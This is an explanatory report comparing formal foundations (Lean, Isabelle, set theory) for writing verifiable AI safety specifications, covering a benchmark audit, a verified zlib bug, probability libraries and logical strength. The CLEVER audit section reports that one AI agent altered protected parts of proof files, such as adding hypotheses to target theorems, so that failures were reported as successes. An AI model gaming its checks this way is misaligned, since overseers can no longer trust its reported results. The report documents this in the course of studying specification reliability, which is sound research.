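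### An audit of 161 specifications in Lean

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence of how often formal specifications are wrong. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. An AI system has to write its own specification from the English and prove it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference.

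Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent had to argue either that one was wrong or that both were defensible readings of the English. The audit's verdicts came from Claude's runs, which the team inspected. They found 80 of the 161 reference specifications to be flawed, and the benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose verdicts had not counted towards the result, together flagged 77 of the 81 flawed entries. (The extra entry had a faulty helper function.)

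In 48 of the 80, the mistake was in how the idea was written in Lean. The most common error, in 15 problems, was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". On the three-state machine, this would turn "in every state, if the machine is Strained, the controller cools" into "in every state, the machine is Strained and the controller cools", which no controller satisfies. Another 12 were missing parentheses. Without them, Lean parses a formula meant as "the failure bound holds, and if the warning light is on, the controller cools" as "if the failure bound holds and the light is on, the controller cools", which makes the bound an assumption instead of a requirement.

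Conventional values caused a tenth of the flawed specifications, less than the arguments about 1/0 might suggest. Four specifications went wrong because arithmetic on natural numbers rounds down or stops at zero, and four because looking up an element beyond the end of a list returns a default value. Most of the other errors seem possible in any foundation that has "and" and "if", but the audit covered only Lean, so we can't tell from it whether people make fewer of them in Isabelle or TLA+.

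Proving programs correct revealed only about half of the flaws. Claude reported a faulty reference at that stage for 44 of the 81 entries, and for 34 it wrote a program and proved that the program met the faulty specification. These 34 included 13 of the 17 entries whose flaw weakened the specification, but only 21 of the other 64. An error that makes a specification easier to satisfy also makes the proof easier, though Lamport and Paulson may well be right to expect proofs to expose type errors quickly.

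Even the equivalence proofs could be vacuous. An equivalence proof in CLEVER must show that a program satisfies one specification on all inputs exactly when it satisfies the other on all inputs. This is trivially true if no program can satisfy either, and Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program for each specification, which is another form of the instance check. They also had to guard against tampering, because in early runs Kimi often changed parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding a hypothesis to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these changes caused failures to be reported as successes.

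The specifications that Claude wrote had fewer errors and different ones, mostly missing constraints. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) reports a similar omission by another model. Its specification should have required that two numbers have no common factor, but it required only that they not both be even, so it would accept the pair (3, 6).

CLEVER is one benchmark of short, self-contained functions, so its error rate of one half may not apply to a carefully reviewed safety specification. But its problems were far simpler than a world model, and their specifications had already been published.

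### Who decides what the specification should say?

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) explains why such errors are hard to eliminate. Intent formalization means translating what a user informally wants into specifications a machine can check. Only the user knows whether the translation is right, and the user's request may be ambiguous. A request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one 2 or removing both.

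Lahiri proposes testing a specification against examples before anyone writes the program. The specification should accept each correct pair of input and output and reject the pair if the output is changed. In one case, expert reviewers had labelled a specification for "find the common elements of two lists" as strong. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, without repetitions. Automated tests showed that the empty list always satisfies this. The specification should have required an element to be in the result if and only if it occurs in both lists.

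Users can supply the examples themselves. A system called TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. The study and its programs were small, but the result suggests that people can judge a concrete case more easily than a general formula. The designers of the three-state machine could likewise show an operator a few histories and ask which ones count as failures.

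A successful proof can be a bad sign if the program already exists and may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) points out that an incorrect program should fail verification against a faithful specification. If the program passes, the AI system may have copied its mistake into the specification.

### A verified zlib with an unverified part

The same gap can appear in a whole software project. In 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. De Moura describes the rewrite as code that the AI "proved correct". The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

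In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes removing the theorems and documentation and setting a Claude agent to attack the code. The agent ran more than 105 million tests on automatically generated inputs in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the Lean code itself, which is remarkable for this kind of software, but it found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program. The file lists the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the program tries to reserve that much memory without checking the listed size against the file's actual size.

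The code that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, so kirancodes calls this fault "a missing specification". No choice of foundation would have helped, because a checker can only check theorems that someone has stated. (The agent also found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which is a question of how far to trust the tools.)

The main theorem is also weaker than the word "correct" suggests. A pair of functions that leave the data unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It doesn't cover files that the program's own compressor didn't produce, which are the ones an attacker would send. The project doesn't rely on this theorem alone, since it has other proofs and passes zlib's tests. In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) showed a version that replaces the fixed one-gigabyte limit with a maximum output size chosen by the caller. That version is more general but still covers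 only the compressor's own output.

### Which statements are easiest to read?

If people must check the statements, it matters which foundation a non-specialist can read most easily. There is very little direct evidence on this. De Moura claims that formal mathematics is easier to read than ordinary typeset mathematics because readers can click through to the definitions, but he is Lean's creator. The developers in the TiCoder study judged examples rather than logical formulas, and Lahiri says that how to design tools for discussing specifications with people is largely unexplored.

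We can only guess from the three versions of the controller example which is easiest to review. The set-theoretic condition `c[s] ∈ Allowed[s]` is close to what an engineer learned at school or university. Isabelle's definition of `safe` lists both requirements, the allowed actions and the failure bound, in one line. Lean's `Safe` is shorter, but the reader has to know that the type `Controller` already excludes forbidden actions. The first two probably hide less from someone who sees only the final statement, but across fifty theorems Lean's version leaves fewer conditions to check and fewer chances for one to be left out.

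The risk ratio looks the same in all three notations, so a reader who doesn't know the convention for division can't see the problem in any of them. Even the experts who approved the common-elements specification missed a simpler problem. A non-specialist would probably learn more from a short list of controllers that pass and controllers that fail, with a machine-checked proof for each.

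## World models with probability, uncertainty and continuous change

The three-state machine needs only finite sums, so all three foundations can describe it in a page of definitions. A power grid or a chemical reactor has infinitely many states and changes continuously, and often nobody knows the exact probabilities. For such systems, the choice of foundation depends heavily on how much probability theory and analysis people have already formalized in each, and in what form.

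### What ARIA wants to model

In the 2026 programme thesis, Ammann sets out what a modelling language for Safeguarded AI should cover:

- **Infinite state spaces.** The only restriction is that they be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the space. The real line qualifies because the intervals from −n to n cover it, and each of them is compact. The space of all continuous functions on an interval does not.
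- **Several kinds of dynamics.** In a stochastic model the next state is random, with given probabilities. In a nondeterministic model several next states are possible and the model gives them no probabilities.
- **Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty.** A Bayesian has one probability distribution and updates it on evidence. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, no single distribution is justified. An engineer may know only that the chance of straining is between 0.5% and 2%.
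- **Temporal and counterfactual specifications.** A probabilistic temporal claim might be "with probability at least 0.999, the machine cools within five steps of every warning". A counterfactual claim compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's example is an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.
- **Neural networks.** Ammann considers these more of a practical problem than a logical one, since a neural network is a continuous function. But the language should expose its tensors (arrays of numbers) so that algorithms can exploit them.

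Ammann's counterfactual example is easy to state in any foundation, because it compares the failure probabilities of two controllers in the same world model. A claim about a single event is harder to state. Suppose the machine fails in 10% of runs with the controller and in 10% without it. These could be the same runs or entirely different ones, and a table of transition probabilities doesn't determine which. A specification can state that "this failure would have happened anyway" only if the world model specifies how the random outcomes in the two runs are related.

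### From three states to a temperature

Suppose the machine is a furnace whose state is a real number x, its temperature in degrees above normal. The furnace fails when x reaches 400. Under a careful controller, each step halves x and adds a random disturbance with average 0 and variance at most 1.

A table can't describe this furnace, because there are infinitely many temperatures and, for a typical disturbance, the probability of hitting any particular one exactly is zero. The modeller has to assign probabilities to sets of temperatures instead, such as "between 20 and 30". Not every set can be given a probability, because the axiom of choice yields sets of real numbers so irregular that they have no length. The modeller therefore picks a σ-algebra, a collection of sets that contains the whole space and is closed under complements and countable unions. Its members are called measurable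 sets. For real numbers, the usual choice is the smallest σ-algebra that contains all the intervals.

The world model then becomes a Markov kernel. Degenne (2025), in *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, defines this as a function κ that assigns a probability measure κ(x) to each state x and satisfies one further condition. For every measurable set B, the probability κ(x)(B) must be a measurable function of x. This makes it possible to take the average over x, which one has to do as soon as there is a second step:

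```
fail(0, x)     = 1 if x ≥ 400, otherwise 0
fail(k + 1, x) = 1 if x ≥ 400, otherwise ∫ fail(k, y) κ(x)(dy)
```

Leaving out this condition creates another way for a specification to go wrong. For example, if a controller switches between two dangerous actions according to whether the temperature belongs to some very irregular set, its one-step failure probability is not a measurable function of x. In both Isabelle and Lean, the ordinary integral of such a function is 0 by convention, so the definition above gives a failure probability of 0 over two steps, and also over 100. Nobody could build this controller, but an AI system that had to prove "a safe controller exists" could use it in the proof. Mathlib's type of kernels rules it out, because every kernel contains a proof that it is measurable.

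The certificate from the first section carries over surprisingly well. Instead of one number for each of 303 combined states, it is a formula that covers every temperature x and every number k of remaining steps:

B(k, x) = (x² + k) / 160,000

If x is 400 or more, the furnace has failed and B is at least 1, as required. Otherwise, the average of x² after one step is x²/4 plus the variance of the disturbance, so it is at most x² + 1. The average of B(k, ·) after the step is therefore at most (x² + 1 + k) / 160,000, which is B(k + 1, x). By induction, B is an upper bound on the failure probability. With 100 steps left and x = 0, the bound is 100/160,000, or 0.000625, so the furnace meets the old limit of 0.001.

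This is a simple relative of the supermartingale certificates on Ammann's list of evidence that the language should support. For more complicated systems, B may be a trained neural network. The checker must then confirm an inequality for infinitely many x, and the theorem that the inequality is sufficient requires a library with integrals.

### A measure on infinite histories

The recursive definition of `fail` is enough for 100 steps. But a claim such as "with probability 1, the furnace returns to its normal temperature infinitely often" is about infinite histories. Stating it requires a probability measure on the set of all such histories, which the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem provides for any sequence of Markov kernels.

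Marion (2025), in *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib*, explains the proof. An event that depends only on the first n states gets its probability from applying the kernels n times. A standard extension theorem turns these probabilities into a measure on infinite histories, provided they tend to 0 along any shrinking sequence of such events whose members have no history in common. To prove this, suppose the probabilities stay above some ε > 0. Then there must be a first state x₁ from which they all stay at or above ε, then a second state x₂, and so on. The history x₁, x₂, … belongs to every event in the sequence, so the events have a history in common.

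Johannes Hölzl had already formalized the theorem in Isabelle/HOL in 2017, but only for systems with the same state space at every step. Marion's version lets each step have its own space, which dependent types make easy to state. It can also take any finite history and produce the distribution of the full infinite history.

This generality caused Marion the same kind of trouble that the type `History (1 + n)` caused earlier. Lean won't accept a value of type X(n) where the code requires one of type X(n + 1 − 1). The textbook proof joins a history from step 1 to a with another from step a + 1 to b, and in Lean each join requires an explicit conversion. Products of three spaces also cause trouble. (X × Y) × Z and X × (Y × Z) are different types, so the associative law for one of the main operations on kernels doesn't type-check as textbooks write it.

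Marion solved the problem by working only with histories that start at step 0. For any a and b, he defined a kernel that takes a history up to step a and returns a random history up to step b. If b is smaller than a, the kernel cuts the history short. Going from a to b and then from b to c is then ordinary composition, with no conversions. Hölzl's proof used only whole infinite sequences, which avoids the problem altogether. Marion thinks this makes some manipulations easier but the final result less practical for building Markov chains.

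### Structure on a type or on a set

Hölzl's approach depends on how Isabelle represents measurable spaces. In Isabelle, a measure is an object that contains its own underlying set and σ-algebra, and one type can have any number of these objects. Mathlib normally attaches a σ-algebra to a type through a type class, so Lean finds it automatically from the type.

Suppose someone wants to model only temperatures between 0 and 400. In Isabelle, they can use a measure whose underlying set is that interval, and its members are still ordinary real numbers. In Lean, they can define a subtype, which requires conversions between its elements and the real numbers, or keep all the real numbers and give those outside the interval probability zero. Lean users often prefer the second option. Marion arranged much of the proof to avoid what Lean users call "subtype hell".

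The difference also affects how to represent partial knowledge. Probability theorists describe what a controller has learned after n steps by a smaller σ-algebra on the set of histories, which contains only the events that the first n steps decide. Isabelle treats this as another measurable space on the same type. Lean users have to name the smaller σ-algebra explicitly, because the type class would otherwise supply the larger one. But they avoid the repeated proofs that points belong to the space, which Isabelle's definitions often require.

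Set theory resembles Isabelle here, since the structure belongs to a set. It also solves Marion's problem with joining histories. A history from step 1 to a is a function on {1, …, a}, so it can be joined to one that starts at a + 1 by taking the union of two sets of pairs. Nobody seems to have used this advantage, though. Mizar and Metamath have measures and basic probability, but apparently no comparable theory of kernels or infinite histories. Isabelle/ZF and TLA+ have even less.

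### What the libraries contain

| | Isabelle/HOL | Lean | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov kernels | yes | yes | yes |
| Infinite histories | yes, with one state space for all steps | yes, with a separate space for each step | infinite products of measures, for independent steps |
| Decision processes | algorithms for finite MDPs | convergence of learning on finite MDPs | value iteration on finite MDPs |
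| Random functions (quasi-Borel spaces) | yes | yes | yes |
| Differential equations | existence theorem and a verified numerical solver | existence theorem | existence theorem |
| Sets of distributions | discrete models | semantics of programs | distributions with finitely many outcomes |

Isabelle has the most complete treatment of decision-making. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022) define MDPs for general state and action spaces and construct the measure on infinite histories with Hölzl's theorem. They use the Giry monad, a set of operations for chaining random experiments, to describe each step as picking an action at random, picking the next state given that action, and returning both. Two earlier formalizations had defined the value of a policy by a convenient formula that avoids infinite histories. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz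 start from the textbook definition and prove that it agrees with the formula. Their approach is better for a specification because readers can compare the definition with a textbook.

They also produced verified programs that find optimal policies for problems with millions of transitions. The fastest setup runs nearly all the iterations in an unverified floating-point program and the last one in the verified program. But these algorithms require finitely many states and actions. To use them on the furnace, someone would first have to divide the temperatures into bands and prove that the resulting model still describes the furnace.

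Mathlib is strongest on conditional probability. Degenne's main theorem on this is the disintegration theorem, which splits a joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of the first and a kernel that gives the second in terms of the first. Bayesian updating on a continuous measurement depends on this because the exact value measured usually had probability zero, and one can't divide by zero. The theorem's assumptions about the spaces hold for every σ-compact space whose topology comes from a distance, which covers most engineering models, but they don't hold for every σ-compact space. Degenne notes that the developments of kernels in Isabelle and Rocq don't discuss conditional distributions, but Isabelle's archive has a separate entry on disintegration.

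In October 2025, Mathlib still lacked the lemmas that connect a sequence of kernels to the measure that the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem builds from it. One such lemma would show that if each kernel depends only on the latest state, then the future of the resulting process, given its current state, is independent of earlier states. Degenne says these lemmas are needed before anyone can conveniently formalize sequential machine learning algorithms.

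All three systems have a formalization of quasi-Borel spaces, which are used to reason about random functions. A learning algorithm that returns a controller returns a function, and we may want to state the probability that this function is safe. But no σ-algebra on the measurable functions from real numbers to real numbers makes applying a function to a number a measurable operation. LLM4Rocq's *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq* explains that quasi-Borel spaces avoid this problem by replacing measurable sets with "random elements", the permitted ways of turning a random real number into an element of the space. In Isabelle, Hirata, Minamide and Sato (2023) used an improved version of the formalization to verify a program that estimates averages by random sampling, with a proof of about 140 lines instead of 450. Many AI controllers don't need this theory, because a neural network with a fixed architecture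 is determined by a finite list of numbers.

### Sets of probability distributions

The libraries cover Knightian uncertainty less than any other requirement. Its usual mathematical form is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For finite spaces, *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) defines the lower expectation of a quantity as its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set, and the upper expectation as its largest.

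If the three-state machine's chance of straining can be anything from 0.005 to 0.02, the careful controller's failure probability over 100 steps ranges from about 0.0005 to 0.0019. The upper value is above 0.001, so the controller no longer meets the specification.

Every foundation can already express worst-case claims like this one by quantifying over ordinary models, instead of building a set of distributions into the world model. The claim becomes "for every sequence of kernels whose disturbances have average 0 and variance at most 1, the failure probability is at most 0.001". The furnace certificate proves this, since it uses nothing else about the disturbances, and it allows their distribution to change from step to step. Finite MDPs can also express worst-case claims by letting nature, rather than the controller, choose among the possible distributions.

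The missing piece is a way to calculate with sets of distributions, by chaining them over many steps and updating them on evidence. This is mathematically harder than calculating with single distributions. Suppose a valve is in one of two positions, nobody knows which, and a fair coin decides where to send the coolant. If the valve's position was fixed before the toss, the coolant gets through with probability ½. If something can move the valve after seeing the toss, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The standard way to combine sets with chance, the convex powerset monad, gives ½ if the program chooses the valve's position first and the full range if it tosses the coin first, even though neither line of the program refers to the other.

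Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, repair this by naming each source of Knightian uncertainty and recording the names in the types, so that the order of independent steps no longer matters. Their language is embedded in Haskell, whose type checker enforces the rules, so it is a tool for computing with such models and not a library of theorems about them.

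Parts of the theory have been formalized in proof assistants. *A Trustful Monad for Axiomatic Reasoning with Probability and Nondeterminism* (2020) uses Rocq to formalize convex sets of distributions with finitely many outcomes. Reservoir's *Lean Formalization of the Convex Powerdomain* describes a Lean library whose sets must be nonempty, convex and closed, and meet a further condition suited to reasoning about programs. Requiring the sets to be nonempty also guards against vacuous specifications.

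*A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) works out rules for updating credal sets on evidence in continuous spaces, but only on paper. No library seems to combine credal sets on continuous spaces with updating and infinite histories, which is roughly what ARIA requires.

### A specialised logic: KeYmaera X

A world model must also describe how physical systems change between the controller's decisions. Isabelle's library on differential equations includes a solver that Fabian Immler used to verify the numerical part of a famous proof about the Lorenz attractor, a model of chaotic weather. However, it is laborious to write every argument about a controller directly in terms of solutions and derivatives. One alternative is a small logic designed for such systems, and the best-known example is André Platzer's differential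 dynamic logic, which the prover KeYmaera X implements.

Suppose the furnace heats up by 5 degrees per second when it runs and cools by 2 degrees per second otherwise. The controller decides at least once per second, and runs the furnace only if x is at most 395. In this logic, the claim that x never exceeds 400 is:

```
x ≤ 400 → [ ( ( (?x ≤ 395; u := 5)  ∪  u := −2 );
              t := 0;
              {x′ = u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1} )* ] x ≤ 400
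```

The square brackets mean "after every possible run of the program inside". ∪ means a free choice between two options, `?` tests a condition, and the star repeats the program any number of times. In the curly brackets, x changes at rate u and t measures the time since the last decision. This phase can end at any moment but can't continue past t = 1.

To prove the claim, one shows that a single round preserves x ≤ 400. If the furnace runs, x starts at 395 or less and rises by at most 5. If the furnace cools, x falls. For equations without a convenient solution, the logic has rules that use only the direction of change. For example, a system can't leave the safe region if it moves inwards everywhere on the boundary.

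KeYmaera X has its own small core and isn't built on a proof assistant. But proving its rules correct requires a theory of differential equations in an ordinary foundation. In 2017 Brandon Bohrer, Platzer and colleagues proved the rules sound in both Isabelle/HOL and Coq. Engineers who use KeYmaera X never see either system. The success of both proofs suggests that the choice of foundation matters less when engineers do their everyday work in a specialised logic.

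Restricting the logic to one kind of system makes it convenient, but also means this formula can't include the furnace's random disturbances. KeYmaera X handles continuous change and nondeterminism, but not probability. ARIA requires all three in one model.

### Formalized learning algorithms and neural networks

Several recent projects have formalized parts of AI itself, mostly in Lean. The stated reasons for choosing Lean concern its library and programming language more than its logic.

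Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proves in Lean that two classic learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability 1 on finite MDPs. The work was motivated partly by errors in published proofs. One article on a related algorithm needed an erratum because a major result was wrong. Since convergence concerns infinite histories, Zhang relies on Marion's theorem. Most of the literature proves convergence by comparing the learning algorithm with a differential equation, but this was difficult to do with Mathlib, so Zhang used a newer approach based on the Robbins–Siegmund theorem about random sequences. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and, with help from language models, completed the project in three months of part-time work.

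For neural networks, the most ambitious project is *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to ensure that the network someone verifies is the same as the one that runs. A network usually passes through several file formats before it reaches a verifier, and any of the conversions can change its meaning. TorchLean represents a network as a graph of operations in Lean. The same graph can be evaluated with exact real numbers for proofs, 32-bit floating-point numbers for execution, or intervals for computing bounds. The floating-point evaluation matters because rounding errors can invalidate a guarantee proved for real numbers.

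George and colleagues chose Lean because it is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and because its libraries are growing. They also make good use of dependent types. A tensor's shape is part of its type, so a network whose layers don't fit together fails to type-check. The parameters form a list of tensors that can differ in shape, which Harrison's matrix types in HOL can't express. Shapes rarely change during a proof, so they cause less trouble than the lengths of histories. George and colleagues leave the fast routines for graphics processors unverified and explicitly mark them as such.

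Two smaller projects also use Lean. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (Leuştean and Macovei, 2025) treats a network as a formula in a many-valued logic and its training as a sequence of deductions. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) checks rules for AI agents in Lean and separates what the kernel has verified from assumptions about deployment, such as the assumption that the monitoring software covers everything the agent does.

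Formal theories of agents under Knightian uncertainty are less developed. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent evaluates each choice by its worst case over a set of models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that infra-Bayesianism goes beyond credal sets because each model combines a probabilistic part with an added constant. It also implements such agents for finite problems. A machine-checked version of the general theory would need the same missing library of sets of distributions, and would also need to formalize these constants.

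### Does ARIA's categorical language replace the foundation?

Differential dynamic logic, MDPs and neural networks each have their own notation, and ARIA doesn't want to commit to any one. Ammann is betting on a common language based on category theory, the mathematics of objects and the arrows between them. Circuits, Petri nets and program graphs are all diagrams of this kind, so one language might express them all and let people connect models of different types.

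*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026), which ARIA funded, shows how this could work. Its systems have states, outputs and inputs, and the available inputs may depend on the current output, just as the allowed actions of the three-state machine depend on its state. The same definitions apply whether a step produces a new state, a set of states, a probability distribution, or a direction of change, which gives differential equations.

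Each component comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. To certify it, one proves two things:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

For example, the furnace might stay below 400 degrees if its coolant is cold enough, and a pump might guarantee that the coolant is cold enough if the pump has power. The pump's guarantee implies the furnace's assumption, so the furnace stays below 400 degrees whenever the pump has power, and nobody has to analyse the combined system from scratch.

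A second rule covers changes in the level of detail. If a map from a detailed model to a simpler one respects the dynamics, then a certificate for the simple model also certifies the detailed one. Univalence can't transfer results between two such models.

Capucci and Myers focus on the algebra and leave practical implementations to future work. The safety conditions in their main examples are yes-or-no properties of states, so a limit such as "fails with probability at most 0.001" would need further work.

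Anyone who uses this language still has to choose a logical foundation. The rule for combining the furnace and the pump is a theorem, and to check it by machine, someone has to define systems, maps and probability distributions in a logic that a kernel implements. Ammann assumes this too, calling for a database in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms" and listing dependent type theory among the earlier work to build on.

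Postponing the choice of foundation could still be valuable. If people write their world models in a common language with a precise meaning, the models could remain usable after any particular proof assistant falls out of use, and different teams could translate them into different foundations. Differential dynamic logic is an encouraging precedent, though it is far smaller than what ARIA has in mind.

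The categorical approach also favors some foundations over others. Its theorems are about whole categories of systems and the maps between them, which simple type theory handles awkwardly. Lean's Mathlib library already treats measurable spaces and Markov kernels as a category, so some of the work is already done in Lean. In set theory, the collection of all measurable spaces is too large to be a set, so a formalization must either restrict the size of the spaces or assume stronger axioms.

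ARIA hasn't settled on one version of the language either. Its Safeguarded AI web page lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. Their approaches include string diagrams, Petri nets and event structures. ARIA intends the work to result in a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages, and whoever formalizes it will have to choose a foundation.

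## Logical strength, and specifications that refer to their own proofs

The three foundations also differ in what their axioms can prove. All three are more than strong enough for nearly everything in the last section, including integrals and infinite histories, so most people who write specifications never notice the difference. It starts to matter when a specification is about proofs. The main example is a specification that allows an AI system to replace itself with any successor that someone has proved safe.

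### Consistency strength

A theory is consistent if it doesn't prove a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Logicians use this to rank theories by consistency strength. If theory S proves that theory T is consistent, S ranks higher, because T can't prove this about itself. Two theories are equiconsistent if elementary reasoning shows that each is consistent provided the other is.

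From weakest to strongest, the main theories are:

| Theory | Consistency strength |
|---|---|
| Martin-Löf type theory | a small fragment of second-order arithmetic |
| Higher-order logic (Isabelle/HOL, HOL4, HOL Light) | at most ZFC without the axiom of replacement |
| ZFC (Metamath) | ZFC |
| Lean | ZFC plus, for each number n, the axiom "there are at least n inaccessible cardinals" |
| Mizar's set theory | ZFC plus an inaccessible cardinal above every set |

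Paulson calls higher-order logic "much, much weaker" than ZF. Higher-order logic starts with an infinite type. Users can form the type of its subsets, the type of sets of those subsets, and so on, but each type involves only finitely many steps. In ZFC, the axiom of replacement collects the whole sequence into a single set. That set is large enough to contain a model of higher-order logic, so ZFC proves higher-order logic consistent.

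An inaccessible cardinal does the same for ZFC. It is an uncountable size κ such that any set smaller than κ has fewer than κ subsets, and the union of fewer than κ sets, each smaller than κ, is also smaller than κ. The sets built from the empty set in fewer than κ stages satisfy all the axioms of ZFC.

Lean's place in the table goes back to Werner, in *Sets in Types, Types in Sets*, who in 1997 gave translations in both directions for the calculus behind Rocq and Lean. To translate types into sets, Werner turns a true proposition into a set with one element, a false one into the empty set, and a function type into the set of all functions. Each universe needs an inaccessible cardinal of its own. The opposite translation represents sets as trees. In Lean it begins like this:

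```
inductive PreSet : Type 1 where
  | mk : (A : Type) → (A → PreSet) → PreSet
```

The elements of the set `mk A f` are the values `f a` for every `a` in the type `A`. For example, `mk A f` is the set {x, y} if `A` has two elements and `f` maps one to `x` and the other to `y`. Two sets count as equal if every element of each equals some element of the other. With an axiom of choice, Werner could prove all the axioms of ZFC for these sets, and further universes provide inaccessible cardinals.

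Mario Carneiro determined the exact logical strength of Lean in a 2019 thesis. *Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) quotes his result that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for each n, and that no weaker assumption is enough. The proof doesn't directly cover some features that Lean 4 added later. Avigad and colleagues describe Lean as "just slightly stronger" than ZF, which is fair by the standards of set theorists, who study far larger cardinals.

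Avoiding the axiom of choice doesn't necessarily make Lean much weaker. Carneiro (2026) proved in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that two universes of types and the law of excluded middle ("P or not P") are enough to show that ZF is consistent. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists no axioms for this theorem, because excluded middle appears as a hypothesis. A short list therefore doesn't show that a proof uses only weak principles. Not every dependent type theory is this strong. According to *Proof Theory of Constructive Systems* (2016), there are "aeons" between Martin-Löf type theory and set theory with inaccessible cardinals.

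Equiconsistent theories can prove different theorems. For example, ZFC is equiconsistent with ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", but nobody would trust a proof in the second theory. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) therefore compares the theorems themselves. It shows that Lean and its matching set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. This language can also describe real numbers and continuous functions, because sets of natural numbers can encode them, but it can't quantify over all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

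The result also implies that a program could translate Lean proofs of such statements into Isabelle/ZF, where a second checker could confirm them. Someone would first have to formalize Carneiro's 2019 work in Isabelle/ZF, and Bresolin and Mamino are unsure whether the translator would be practical.

### How much strength a specification needs

The three-state machine needs hardly any logical strength. The careful controller's failure probability is a fraction that can be computed exactly, so `Safe careful` can be checked by a finite calculation. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* that every true statement of this kind is provable even in Robinson arithmetic, which has only the basic rules for addition and multiplication, without induction. A claim about every n, such as "the careful controller fails within n steps with probability at most n/100,000", needs induction,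 which all three foundations have. The furnace needs real numbers and integrals, and higher-order logic is easily strong enough for both.

Research mathematics seldom needs more either. Paulson recalls only a couple of proofs in the ALEXANDRIA project that required the ZF axioms, and even schemes don't seem to go especially high in the hierarchy of sets.

Borel determinacy, a principle about infinite two-player games, is one exception. In 1971 Harvey Friedman showed that any proof of it needs the axiom of replacement, so higher-order logic can't prove it. Engineers also treat a controller and its environment as players in an infinite game, but with far simpler winning conditions.

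If a specification did need ZFC, Isabelle users could use the library that adds a type V of ZF sets. By the replacement axiom, for every function F from V to V and every set x, there is a set whose members are exactly the values F(z) for z ∈ x. Ordinary ZFC requires infinitely many axioms for this, one for each formula that could define F, but higher-order logic requires only one because it can quantify over functions. The combination is slightly stronger than ZFC, because it can define what it means for a formula to be true in V and then prove that ZFC is consistent.

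Lean users have the opposite problem, since their proofs often use more logical strength than the theorem needs. Kevin Buzzard is leading a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In a 2025 discussion among Lean users, he pointed out that the finished proof will be in a theory as strong as ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, although Wiles's original proof didn't use them. Carneiro has considered processing Lean proofs to show that they don't need inaccessible cardinals. Buzzard says this is hard in practice because Lean uses universes everywhere.

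### "No unsafe run exists"

Many safety requirements have the same logical form. Suppose a program P receives an input x, and we can check whether P does anything forbidden in its first s steps by running it for that long. "No unsafe run exists" then means:

for all x and s, P does nothing forbidden on input x within s steps.

Logicians call a statement Π₁ if it says that every number passes a test that a program can carry out in finite time. Inputs can be encoded as numbers, so the claim that a program is safe on every input is Π₁ if each run can be checked in this way. Its negation, that some input leads to an unsafe run, is Σ₁. One bad run is therefore enough to prove a program unsafe, but no finite list of good runs proves it safe.

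The usual way to prove safety is to find an invariant, a property that every step preserves, such as x ≤ 400 in the KeYmaera X example. Induction on the number of steps then covers all runs. Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no program can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but people can still prove particular programs safe.

Some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given theory T. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in T and switches off a furnace's cooling if it finds one. If T is consistent, the program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove that it is.

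Kang and Kim explain why every Π₁ statement proved by a consistent theory T is true. Suppose T proves the Π₁ statement that P is safe, but P isn't. Then P does something forbidden on a particular input within a particular number of steps. Confirming this takes only a finite calculation, so T also proves that P is unsafe and is therefore inconsistent.

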